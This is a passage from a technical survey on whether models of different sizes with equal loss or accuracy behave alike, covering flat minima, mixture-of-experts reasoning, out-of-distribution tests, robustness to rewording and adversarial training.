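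Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found that models with equal loss can still perform differently on benchmarks. A language model's loss falls quickly at first, and then the decline abruptly slows. The slowdown came at a loss of about 2.86 for OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and about 2.64 for the larger OLMo-7B. At a loss of 2.7, the small model is therefore past its slowdown and the large one is not. In such pairs, the small model typically did better on benchmarks. Mircea and colleagues suggest that what a model learns after the slowdown generalises better.

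Du and colleagues had seen something similar in the published results for Meta's LLaMA models. Early in its training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspected that smoothing in the published graphs caused this, but the OLMo result suggests that the large model's early stage of training could also explain it.

### Flat minima

Larger models can also do better at equal loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from a random grammar, a simple random process with hidden states, and an OPT model with a restricted vocabulary. They knew the true probability of every word, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach and train models until their loss was close to it. The models learned to fill in missing words, and most were transformers (the standard design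 for language models) with 2 million to 730 million parameters.

To see what the models had learned, Liu and colleagues froze them and trained a simple classifier on their representations. For the first two sources, it had to identify hidden structure in a sentence, such as a grammatical category. At almost the same loss, scaling up the models improved the classifier's accuracy by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on text from the three sources.

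Models of the same size and nearly the same loss also differed in how useful their representations were. Two 235-million-parameter models had losses of 3.204 and 3.206 on the grammar text, where the lowest possible loss was 3.196. Liu and colleagues had trained the second one adversarially to make its representations less useful. The classifier scored 49.2% with the first model and 42.3% with the second. It scored only 39.7% when it worked directly from the true word probabilities, which achieve the lowest possible loss, so even perfect predictions do not guarantee useful representations.

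Their explanation involves the shape of the loss around a trained model. If the parameters are a position on a landscape and the loss is the height of the ground, training moves the model downhill to a minimum, which may be a narrow ravine or the floor of a wide valley. The wide valley is a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss.

The Hessian is a table that records how the loss curves as the parameters change, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures along each parameter. If every parameter receives a small random nudge with variance σ², the loss at a minimum rises on average by about

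½ × σ² × trace

A smaller trace therefore means a flatter minimum. For models trained on the grammar text, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as model size increased, so the same nudge would raise the loss about 36% less. The classifier's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5% over the same models. To make the traces comparable, Liu and colleagues treated each small model as a large one with duplicated parameters.

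This also suggests why size helps. A large network can imitate any smaller one of the same design, so its flattest minimum is at least as flat as the smaller network's. Training tends to move towards flat minima because text is partly unpredictable, so each batch keeps changing the parameters even after the loss has stopped falling. Liu and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps, these changes move a model towards flatter minima. In a toy language of matching brackets, they also proved that the flattest solution counts the brackets, while sharper ones can use memorisation instead. They note, however, that reaching the minimum loss on real text was computationally infeasible, so the result may not carry over to ordinary language models.

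Later tests of flatness have had mixed results. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, scored 220 fine-tuned versions of two 8-billion-parameter models on four business tasks. Once they took loss into account, flatness did not reliably predict which versions did better. Among nine models without fine-tuning, the flatter ones did much better (correlation −0.90 between curvature and quality), but the correlation shrank to about −0.15 after adjusting for size. O'Neill and colleagues point out that varying the fine-tuning settings is a different test from the one Liu and colleagues ran.

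Flatness seems to affect how much a model forgets. Forgetting means the rise in pretraining loss when fine-tuning moves the parameters. It is roughly half the squared distance moved times the curvature in that direction, so halving the curvature should halve the forgetting. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 60-million-parameter models with either a standard algorithm or one designed to find flat minima. When the models had equal pretraining loss and had learned a new task equally well, those trained with the flat-minima algorithm had forgotten less. Two models can therefore match on both size and loss and still respond differently to further training.

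### Memory and reasoning in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Extra experts therefore add parameters but hardly any computation per token. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) found that extra experts improve memorization more than reasoning. It compared models with equal total or active parameters, not equal loss.

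Their theory shows why adding experts might help with memorisation more than with reasoning. For one-layer models, they proved that a mixture-of-experts model that is too narrow cannot decide whether two points in a network are connected through a single intermediate point, however many experts it has. A somewhat wider dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) can solve this task. Experts are more useful for memorising n arbitrary examples, because the router can divide the examples among them. A dense model needs on the order of n parameters to do this. A mixture-of-experts model needs about as many in total, but only around √(n × m) active parameters, where m is the width. For a million examples and a width of 100, that is about 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

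Experiments agreed with the theory. When models had to memorise a phone book, mixture-of-experts models matched dense ones with the same total parameters while using far less computation. Extra width helped models find the shortest path through a network, but extra experts did not. Jelassi and colleagues also trained models on 65 billion tokens of real text. With equal total parameters, the mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense ones on world knowledge but did worse on common sense and maths.

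In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) compared models with equal training loss. They trained 16-layer models on 125 billion tokens, varying the layer width, the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and the number used for each token (2 to 16). A model's loss largely determined its error rate on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense sentence completion, but not on maths problems. Among models with identical training loss, those that used more experts per token reasoned better.

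Of two models with the same training loss, the one that reasons better may well have fewer total parameters. More experts and more active experts both lower the loss, so at a given width, a model with fewer active experts needs more experts in total to reach the same loss.

Adding experts could make maths performance worse while the loss kept falling. Maths accuracy was best at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for this amount of text. Reinforcement learning on maths problems and, separately, a majority vote over 128 attempts both raised scores, but neither removed the pattern. Nakamura and colleagues caution that with more training text, the best design might have more experts. Changing the learning rate (the size of the training steps) or the initial parameters also produced similar gaps between memory and reasoning, so the number of experts is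 not the only cause.

An earlier study, *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), found that loss predicted most benchmark results well, regardless of how many experts were active. The exception was reading comprehension, where models that used a smaller share of their parameters did worse than others with similar loss. The paper suggests that these models may do too little computation per token.

Looped models give more evidence that computation per token matters. They run each token through the same few layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding parameters. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to add 32 three-digit numbers. A single layer got none of the sums right, but the same layer looped 12 times got 99.6% right, almost equal to a 12-layer model with 12 times as many parameters. In language models trained on 250 billion tokens,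 looped versions had a worse loss and worse recall of facts than unlooped ones of equal depth, but they came close to the unlooped models on reasoning tasks and sometimes did better. These models were not matched on loss, but they show that a model can reason about as well as a larger one despite predicting text less well.

### Rare skills

The small models trained by Huang and colleagues kept losing what they had learned from rare examples because training on common tasks kept changing their parameters. Each batch of text produces a gradient, which determines how the parameters change, and the gradient from common tasks is large while the model still has much to learn about them. Huang and colleagues proved, for their toy network, that the size of this gradient is at most a constant times the square root of what remains to be learned about the common tasks. A wide network can learn nearly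 all of the common material, after which the gradient shrinks and the rare skill lasts until the model sees another example of it.

An experiment to test this kept the total number of rare examples fixed but delivered them in bunches, with gaps of up to 100 batches between bunches. Language models learned the task less well when the gaps were long. Among the toy networks, longer gaps hurt narrow ones far more than wide ones.

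Huang and colleagues also measured how closely the training update from ordinary text aligned with the direction that improves the rare task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In a billion-parameter model, the average was below 0.0001, with a spread of 0.02. In a 20-million-parameter model, it was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, which they attribute to chance overlap between the two.

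This account does not directly apply to models with equal loss. Huang and colleagues explain the part of a large model's advantage that a small model could not match even with unlimited data, so their main case has no equal-loss pair to compare.

Equal loss would not rule out a difference in rare skills either. Their batches held about 4 million tokens, so a task that appears once every ten batches supplies one answer token in about 42 million. If a model went from guessing between two possible answers to being certain of the right one, its loss on that token would fall by 0.69, but its average loss would fall by less than 0.00000002, which is too small a difference for any practical loss match to detect.

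It is not obvious which model would have more rare skills. In the toy experiments, even the widest networks learned rare tasks poorly while much of the common material was still unlearned. A large model stopped early to match a small one may be in a similar state, and it has also been trained on fewer rare examples, so its advantage could be much smaller at equal loss than at the end of training. Huang and colleagues did not test such a pair or study small models trained on far more text than usual.

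### Why the results differ

The studies in which models with the same loss behaved alike compared dense models of one family, trained on the same text with similar methods. Those models' loss was also well above its minimum, where there is still plenty to learn and a lower loss generally means broader ability. Liu and colleagues found their effect near the minimum, where losses are almost equal but representations can still differ. They also used a different measure, how much a simple classifier could extract from the representations. The results from artificial text and from ordinary language models are therefore compatible.

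The type of task matters most when the models differ in design. Recall of common facts follows loss fairly closely, while reasoning also depends on how much computation each token receives and how many layers it passes through. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), for example, a shallow, wide model had a significantly lower training loss than a deep, narrow one trained on the same 250 billion tokens, but did slightly worse on benchmarks. Small and large models of the same family often differ in depth as well as width, so an effect of depth can look like an effect of size.

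*LLMs on the Line* (2025) examined how a model's loss on one set of text predicts its loss on another. Changing the pretraining data shifted this relationship substantially, changing the tokenizer shifted it a little, and changing the architecture had hardly any effect. The mixture-of-experts results are an exception to the finding about architecture, because in some of those models the loss on maths answers rose even as training loss fell.

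Equal loss may mean very little when models come from different developers. O'Neill and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models and three Llama models before fine-tuning. Within each family, models with a lower loss on a task's reference answers did better work on all four business tasks. Across all nine models, the correlation between loss and quality of work was only −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but produced worse work. The two families use different tokenizers and training data, so their losses were not quite on the same scale.

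## Testing equal-scoring models on unfamiliar data

Two models with the same accuracy or loss are known to perform equally well only on the kind of data in the test. An out-of-distribution test keeps the task the same but changes the kind of data, which can reveal whether the models relied on the same cues.

### Choosing what to change

A good test changes a cue or structure that the researcher can name. For example, a model trained on MNLI, a standard dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another, may learn to predict that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. HANS, a diagnostic test for the same task, includes cases where that shortcut fails. "The nurse called the pilot" does not imply "The pilot called the nurse", although the words are identical.

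McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on HANS. The copies started from the same pretrained parameters and trained on the same MNLI examples. They differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting values of the final classifier. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI questions. On HANS questions that swap subject and object, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

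Comparing the copies' answers on MNLI would not have revealed this. The average pair gave the same label to 93.1% of the questions. Two unrelated models with 84% accuracy and three labels to choose from would agree on about 0.84² + 0.16²/2 ≈ 0.718 of them, so the agreement corrected for chance is (0.931 − 0.718)/(1 − 0.718) ≈ 0.75. Yet *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups of copies, one that used syntax and one that treated a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. The two groups also lay in separate valleys of the loss landscape.

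The change in data should leave the right answer clear. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used photographs whose labels people had checked. One of their test sets, ImageNetV2, repeats the collection process of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. People do about equally well on both sets, so when a model does worse on the new one, the problem is probably the model rather than the labels.

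Researchers should also choose the questions, the measure and the margin before seeing either model's results, and they shouldn't build the test from either model's mistakes. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among more accurate models, scores rose steeply with accuracy. Some of that contrast comes from selecting photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong.

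### Repeated training runs

McCoy and colleagues' copies were all the same size, so the spread in their scores on the swapped sentences is a baseline for how much the random seed alone can change the result. If a small model scored 10% on those sentences and a large one scored 50%, the gap could come entirely from chance in training.

The spread between runs may depend on model size, but the evidence is mixed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Part of this variation is due to chance in which questions the test included. With unlimited test questions, the standard deviations would be an estimated 0.21 and 2.08 points, so the larger model's runs differed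 far more in real quality.

*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) found no such pattern in 186 experiments with image classifiers and forecasting models, each repeated with 100 random seeds. Larger image classifiers had fewer outliers but no less spread across seeds, while smaller forecasting models had less spread but more extreme failures. Neither study compared models of different sizes that had equal scores, and both measured ordinary test performance, on which even McCoy and colleagues' copies looked alike. Researchers therefore can't assume that the variation between seeds measured for one model size or test applies to another.

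### A match that breaks on new experiments

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) compared models of different sizes that scored almost equally on familiar data. They fine-tuned language models on Psych-101, a record of 10.7 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Each example is a transcript of one person's session, and the model learns to predict the person's next choice.

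They fine-tuned fourteen models with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Their main comparison uses the eight that could process long transcripts: five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. Some of the others could process so little text at once that they lost 25% to 40% of the choices, so including them would have mixed the effect of size with the effect of missing information.

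The in-distribution test used new participants in familiar experiments. The out-of-distribution test used eighteen experiments that were not in Psych-101. On both tests, Oh and Gobet scored each model with the same kind of loss used in pretraining, the average negative log probability it assigned to what the person actually did. The loss is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Guessing evenly between two options gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

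On the familiar experiments, the eight models scored between 0.509 and 0.537 nats, a spread of 0.028. The best model typically gave the person's choice a probability of 60% (e^−0.509) and the worst 58% (e^−0.537). The models therefore nearly matched on the likelihood of human choices, although Oh and Gobet did not set a margin in advance or match them on accuracy or pretraining loss. On the new experiments, the scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 nats, a spread of 0.244, and the typical probabilities were 45% for the best model and 36% for the worst.

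Fine-tuning closed most of the gap between larger and smaller models on the kinds of experiment it covered, but little of the gap on new ones. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen3 model ten times larger than another was 0.062 nats better on the familiar experiments and 0.118 better on the new ones. Afterwards, its advantage was 0.014 on the familiar experiments and 0.104 on the new ones. For Llama, the advantage fell from 0.177 to 0.026 on familiar experiments and from 0.204 to 0.172 on new ones.

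The models may have matched closely partly because neither could score much better on the familiar test. People are partly unpredictable, which limits how well any model can score, and this limit is called the noise ceiling. If people choose the left option 70% of the time and nothing predicts when, even a perfect model has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61 nats. Two models at 0.61 would tie on this choice however much they differed elsewhere.

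Oh and Gobet's results look consistent with a ceiling. Their reproduction of Centaur, an earlier 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, scored 0.524, in the middle of the same narrow band. Each doubling of the training data also helped the 14-billion-parameter model less than the one before. But Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the limit could come from the training method rather than human unpredictability. Training more added parameters also improved the small models. With the largest LoRA setting, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.513, slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter model with the smallest setting (0.516). These two models would be a good matched pair to test on new experiments, but Oh and Gobet ran their out-of-distribution test at only one, intermediate setting.

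The gap depended heavily on the type of experiment. For tasks with k options, guessing gives a loss of ln k nats, so (ln k − loss)/ln k is the share of the possible improvement over guessing that a model achieved. The table shows the lowest and highest shares among the eight models.

| Type of experiment | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions between described options | 0.53–0.54 | 0.27–0.37 |
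| Multi-step decisions | 0.28–0.32 | 0.48–0.58 |
| Repeated choices with uncertain rewards | 0.46–0.50 | 0.32–0.38 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.56–0.58 | 0.14–0.49 |

The models scored similarly even on new experiments when the task was to choose repeatedly between uncertain rewards, a type common in Psych-101. Their scores differed mostly in the miscellaneous group, which includes judging grammar, interpreting what a speaker means and doing arithmetic. These tasks probably rely more on what a model learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning on Psych-101 could not remove those differences between the models.

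The models differ in family as well as size. The largest Qwen3 model did best on the new experiments and the smallest Llama model did worst, so the full spread reflects both differences. The two 8-billion-parameter models differed by 0.08 nats, about a third of the spread. Much of that gap came from one experiment in which people typed numerical estimates, where every Llama model did worse than every Qwen3 model. Still, average loss fell with each increase in size within both families, from 0.92 to 0.79 in Qwen3 and from 1.03 to 0.88 in Llama. Oh and Gobet give one result per model and no seed baseline, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a consistent order.

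Likelihood can also exaggerate differences in what the models would choose. On a language task with four options, random guessing gives a loss of 1.39 nats, and the smallest Llama model's loss was 1.49. It must have assigned too much probability to options that people did not choose. A model with the same top choices that spread its probability more evenly would have had a lower loss. An accuracy test on the same experiments might therefore show a smaller gap, or at least a different one.

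Finally, the eighteen experiments were not in the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data may have included published papers about them. Larger models would probably have memorized more of those papers, so part of their advantage could come from recall rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar data.

### Accuracy on the line

Work on image classifiers gives the main evidence against a separate effect of size. Taori and colleagues started by noting that a smaller drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. If one model falls from 80% to 75% on new photographs and another from 90% to 76%, the second has the larger drop but still scores higher on the new photographs.

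Their solution was to work out what score to expect. They plotted accuracy on the new photographs against accuracy on the old ones for 78 standard models and fitted a curve, β. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that curve:

ρ = accuracy on new data − β(accuracy on old data)

If standard models that scored 80% on the old photographs typically scored 68% on the new ones, and those that scored 90% typically scored 80%, the first model would have an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −4 points. When two models have exactly equal scores on the old data, β is the same for both and cancels out, so the difference in their effective robustness is the difference between their scores on the new data.

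Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers this way. Changing the architecture rarely raised accuracy on unfamiliar data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicted, but training on larger and more varied datasets sometimes did. A model trained on 11,000 image categories instead of the usual 1,000 scored 2.1 points above the prediction. Another, trained on 300 million images, scored 0.2 points below it, so more data was not enough by itself.

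Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended this to satellite images, wildlife photographs and other data in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models. They converted each accuracy to a probit, the number of standard deviations it corresponds to on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). For many pairs of old and new data, the converted scores fell almost exactly on a straight line. Scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, explained 99.7% of the variation in scores on a recreated version of it. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. If this held everywhere, models that scored equally on the old data would always score equally on the new data.

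A simple mathematical model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose each image is a long list of numbers that contains a signal for its class plus random noise. In the new data, the signal is α times as strong, the noise is γ times as strong, and everything also shifts in a random direction. With thousands of numbers per image, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to whatever direction a given model relies on, so the shift hardly affects any model. Miller and colleagues proved that, for simple linear classifiers,

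probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)

If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model that scores 90% on the old data has a probit of 1.28. On the new data, this becomes about 0.90, or an accuracy of 81.5%. A model that scores 93% on the old data would get 84.9%. Two models that match within a 3-point margin could therefore be 3.4 points apart on the new data even if size itself has no effect, and researchers should allow for this when they set the second margin.

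### Separating size from ordinary accuracy

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether larger image classifiers handle altered pictures better than their accuracy on ordinary pictures would predict. They used an image generator to add 14 changes, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style, at five strengths each to pictures of 100 kinds of object. Larger classifiers generally held up better, but they also tended to be more accurate on ordinary pictures.

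Partial correlation separates the two. It first uses ordinary accuracy to predict both model size and accuracy on the altered pictures. It then measures whether the leftovers are related, that is, whether models that are larger than their ordinary accuracy would predict also do better than predicted on altered pictures. Writing s for size, o for ordinary accuracy and n for accuracy on the new pictures, the formula is

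r(s,n given o) = (r(s,n) − r(s,o) × r(o,n)) / √((1 − r(s,o)²)(1 − r(o,n)²))

Suppose size correlates 0.8 with ordinary accuracy, ordinary accuracy correlates 0.9 with new accuracy, and size correlates 0.72 with new accuracy. The numerator of the partial correlation between size and new accuracy, controlling for ordinary accuracy, is then 0.72 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0. In this example, size correlates with new accuracy only because larger models tend to have higher ordinary accuracy.

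Dünkel and colleagues tested DeiT3, a family of image classifiers in five sizes, and found that at a given ordinary accuracy, larger models did slightly worse on unfamiliar data, if anything (partial correlation −0.358). The researchers conclude that the advantage of larger models comes from their higher ordinary accuracy, not from their extra parameters.

That figure deserves less weight than they give it, because their results also include pairs of models whose accuracy on unaltered pictures matches to the nearest percentage point.

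| Pair of classifiers | Unaltered pictures | Strongest alterations |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT3 small and DeiT3 huge | 92% and 92% | 77% and 81% |
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 | 90% and 90% | 72% and 73% |
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87% and 87% | 69% and 81% |

In the DeiT3 family, the larger model has a clear advantage. With about 32,000 pictures at each strength, the four-point gap is much larger than sampling error, although each size was trained only once. Across all five sizes, accuracy on unaltered pictures was 91% or 92% with no upward trend, while accuracy under the strongest alterations rose with each increase in size. This is hard to reconcile with a negative partial correlation, which is based on only five models, no matter how many alterations are included.

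The two ResNets differ in size but behave almost identically. The largest gap, 12 points, is between two models with the same image architecture but different training. CLIP was trained on pictures paired with text, and the other model on ImageNet's labels. CLIP was also used to filter the test pictures, which may have favoured it, but a gap this large suggests that training can matter more than model size.

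### When a match carries over

Miller and colleagues also found changes in the data that broke the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. In one test, models had to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in their training data, where the staining and imaging were different. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Large differences remained even after averaging ten training runs of each model, so random seeds did not fully explain them.

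Even for simple changes to the data, how well ordinary accuracy predicts the new scores depends on the kind of change. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in the new scores. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs, ordinary accuracy explained 93%. The patterned noise makes the task harder in roughly the same way for every model, while plain noise can hide faint details that only some models use.

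Pretraining can also put models on different lines. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, classifiers pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained only on wildlife photographs. On satellite images, both kinds followed the same line. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet may help a classifier handle new viewpoints, which would help with wildlife photographs but not with satellite images, because those are all taken from overhead.

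Equal scores on familiar data are therefore a good guide to how models will compare on unfamiliar data when the models learned from similar data, the test left room for their scores to differ, and the new data is harder for all of them in much the same way. They are a poor guide when the new data changes a cue that only one model relies on, as HANS does, or when one model's pretraining covers the new material better, as may be true in Oh and Gobet's miscellaneous experiments.

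Researchers can check which case applies by testing other models from the same families on both the old and the new data. If plotting the new scores against the old ones gives a tight line, the original pair will probably also score equally on that new data. If the points scatter, researchers need to test the pair directly, preferably with several training runs of each model. For most commercial language models, outsiders know too little about the training data to assume the scores would form a line, and they can't repeat the training. They can therefore measure a gap on new data but can't tell how much of it comes from size.

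## Testing equal-scoring models under rewording, attack and modification

Even on familiar questions, two models with equal scores may respond differently when someone rewords the question, an adversary tries to make the model fail, or a developer changes the model's parameters. The models need to be compared under each of these conditions separately, because a model can withstand one and not another.

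### Harmless changes of wording and settings

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each model answered every question in 24 configurations, which combined two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples in the prompt, three noise settings (one with no noise) and two temperatures. Temperature sets how randomly the model picks its words. A model counted as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

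Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that mastering a task makes a model robust on it, because a question that is truly easy for a model stays easy however it is worded. In their view, consistency depends mostly on competence at the particular task and will improve without special effort as models do.

The models' consistency is well above what high accuracy alone would produce. A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all 24 versions of a question right only 0.97²⁴ ≈ 48% of the time. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, all nine models scored 95% to 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. Their errors were therefore concentrated in a few hard reviews.

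However, the 92.4% comes from comparing results across datasets with average accuracies ranging from 45% to 97%. Much of it reflects the difference between easy and hard datasets, so it is weaker evidence about whether two models with equal accuracy on one dataset are equally consistent on that dataset.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues themselves report an exception. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within one point of each other on BoolQ, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. Both are mixture-of-experts models, with about 117 billion and 21 billion total parameters but only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion active.

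A sample of 100 questions is enough to distinguish a gap this large from zero. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22/100 + 0.56 × 0.44/100) ≈ 6.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 35 points. A paired interval would require the results for each question, but we can work out how wide it could be. The standard error is largest if the larger model alone was consistent on 44 questions and the smaller model alone on 22, which gives √((0.66 − 0.22²)/100) ≈ 7.8 points. The interval is then about 7 to 37 points, which still excludes zero.

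The pair is also one of 216 possible comparisons (36 pairs of models on six datasets), so a large gap could occur by chance. That seems unlikely here, because the same two models differed by 40 points in consistency on MMLU, where their accuracy differed by six points. Some of the inconsistency may come from random word choice rather than the wording of the prompt, since the configurations included different temperatures.

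Two Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters show no such gap. In results that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues took from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, the models scored 91% and 90% on WikiTableQuestions, and both had a robustness of 0.76. On FinQA, which uses financial reports, they scored 37% and 36%, both with a robustness of 0.49. ToRR measures robustness by how much a model's score on a question varies, so these figures aren't comparable with the gpt-oss ones. A model that fails consistently can also get a high robustness score. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, for example, scored 4% on FinQA with a robustness of 0.63. The match on WikiTableQuestions, where both larger models scored well, is therefore more informative than the one on FinQA. In both the Llama and the gpt-oss pair, the larger model has about six times as many total parameters, so the size ratio alone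 can't explain why only the gpt-oss pair shows a gap.

Larger samples also include pairs that match on both accuracy and consistency. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases that had passed checks for equivalent meaning, with randomness removed from the models' word choice. On 989 GSM8K problems, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored 94.6% and 94.2%, and gave conflicting results across paraphrases on 17.2% and 16.5% of the problems. The 95% interval for this 0.7-point difference in conflict rates is about ±3.3 points, which rules out a difference close to the size of the gpt-oss gap. GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 scored 94.9% and 94.0%, with conflicts on 15.9% and 15.1% of problems. Across the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent, but they were also more accurate.

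Two models with similar near-zero scores can differ widely in how they respond to rewording. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.1% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.9%. Faghih and colleagues graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the grade changed with the wording on 47% of questions for the Qwen model but only 4% for the Llama model. The Llama model's grades rarely changed because it declined to answer almost every question.

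Moving the instruction within the prompt can also separate models that score about the same. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave models 500 news items to sort by topic. With the instruction next to the text, Llama-3.2-3B scored 74.7% and Mistral-7B 73.9%. With the instruction farther away, they scored 27.6% and 41.6%. Llama, the smaller model, lost more on this task, but on SST-2, a test of sentiment in film reviews, Llama lost 22 points and Mistral lost 45.

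Phi-4-mini and Gemma-3-4B are similar in size (about 4 billion parameters each) and in SST-2 score (92.1% and 92.3%), but moving the instruction lowered Phi's score by 6 points and Gemma's by 44. Across ten models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, size did not reliably predict how much accuracy varied between prompts (correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, and none were statistically significant).

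### Model family and the limits of mastery

A model's family may matter more than its size. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, asked 15 models from six families to play 100 characters and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. They asked each question ten times per character and defined moral robustness as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108, so its answers typically varied by less than 0.01 points. The least robust models scored about 3.3, and their answers typically varied by 0.3 points.

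Costa and colleagues measured robustness as stability when a prompt is repeated, rather than reworded. Model family explained 96% of the variance in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and they found no effect of size. They infer that post-training determines this kind of robustness. Sorting their 15 models into six groups at random would explain about 5/14, or 36%, of the variance on average, so 96% is still very high. The evidence on size is weaker. Many of the developers don't publish parameter counts, so the researchers could only rank models within a series, such as GPT-4.1 Nano, Mini and the full model. They also did not match the models on accuracy.

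Work on more complex tasks gives less support to the claim that mastery brings robustness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. It measured how consistent the agents were between runs, how well they coped with faults and rewording, and how well they predicted their own failures. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved far less than accuracy, so a rising score on a hard task doesn't guarantee reliability. This doesn't refute Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who studied short answers and expect robustness only once a model has nearly mastered a task.

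*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines vision-language reward models, which score recorded behaviour against a written instruction. In both the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to be more sensitive to paraphrases of the instruction, but the models were not matched on score.

### Deliberate attack

An attacker searches for the inputs that make a model fail, so a model that performs well under ordinary rewording may still be easy to attack. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say that their conclusions may not extend to strong attacks.

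Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, provide some of the closest comparisons of models that differ in size but score nearly the same. They fine-tuned Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion on tasks such as spotting spam. They counted an attack as successful only when it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not make it look easier to attack.

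Without defensive training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. The smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models both scored at least 99.5% on spam, where size gave no clear protection. On film reviews, where they scored at least 95.0% and 96.5%, size helped somewhat. Among the Pythia models, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made attacks on the spam task more successful. Size helped most on film reviews, where an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But those two models were not closely matched in accuracy, at 86.1% and 95.5%.

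Defensive training made a much bigger difference than model size. Howe and colleagues repeatedly attacked each model and trained it on the attacked examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, while accuracy on ordinary examples usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. Larger models that started with an advantage kept it, but it didn't grow.

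Larger models were also better protected when the attack differed somewhat from the one used in their training. Some smaller models gained little protection against such an attack, and no size was reliably protected against one that differed more. Two models that are equally robust to a known attack may therefore not be equally robust to a new one.

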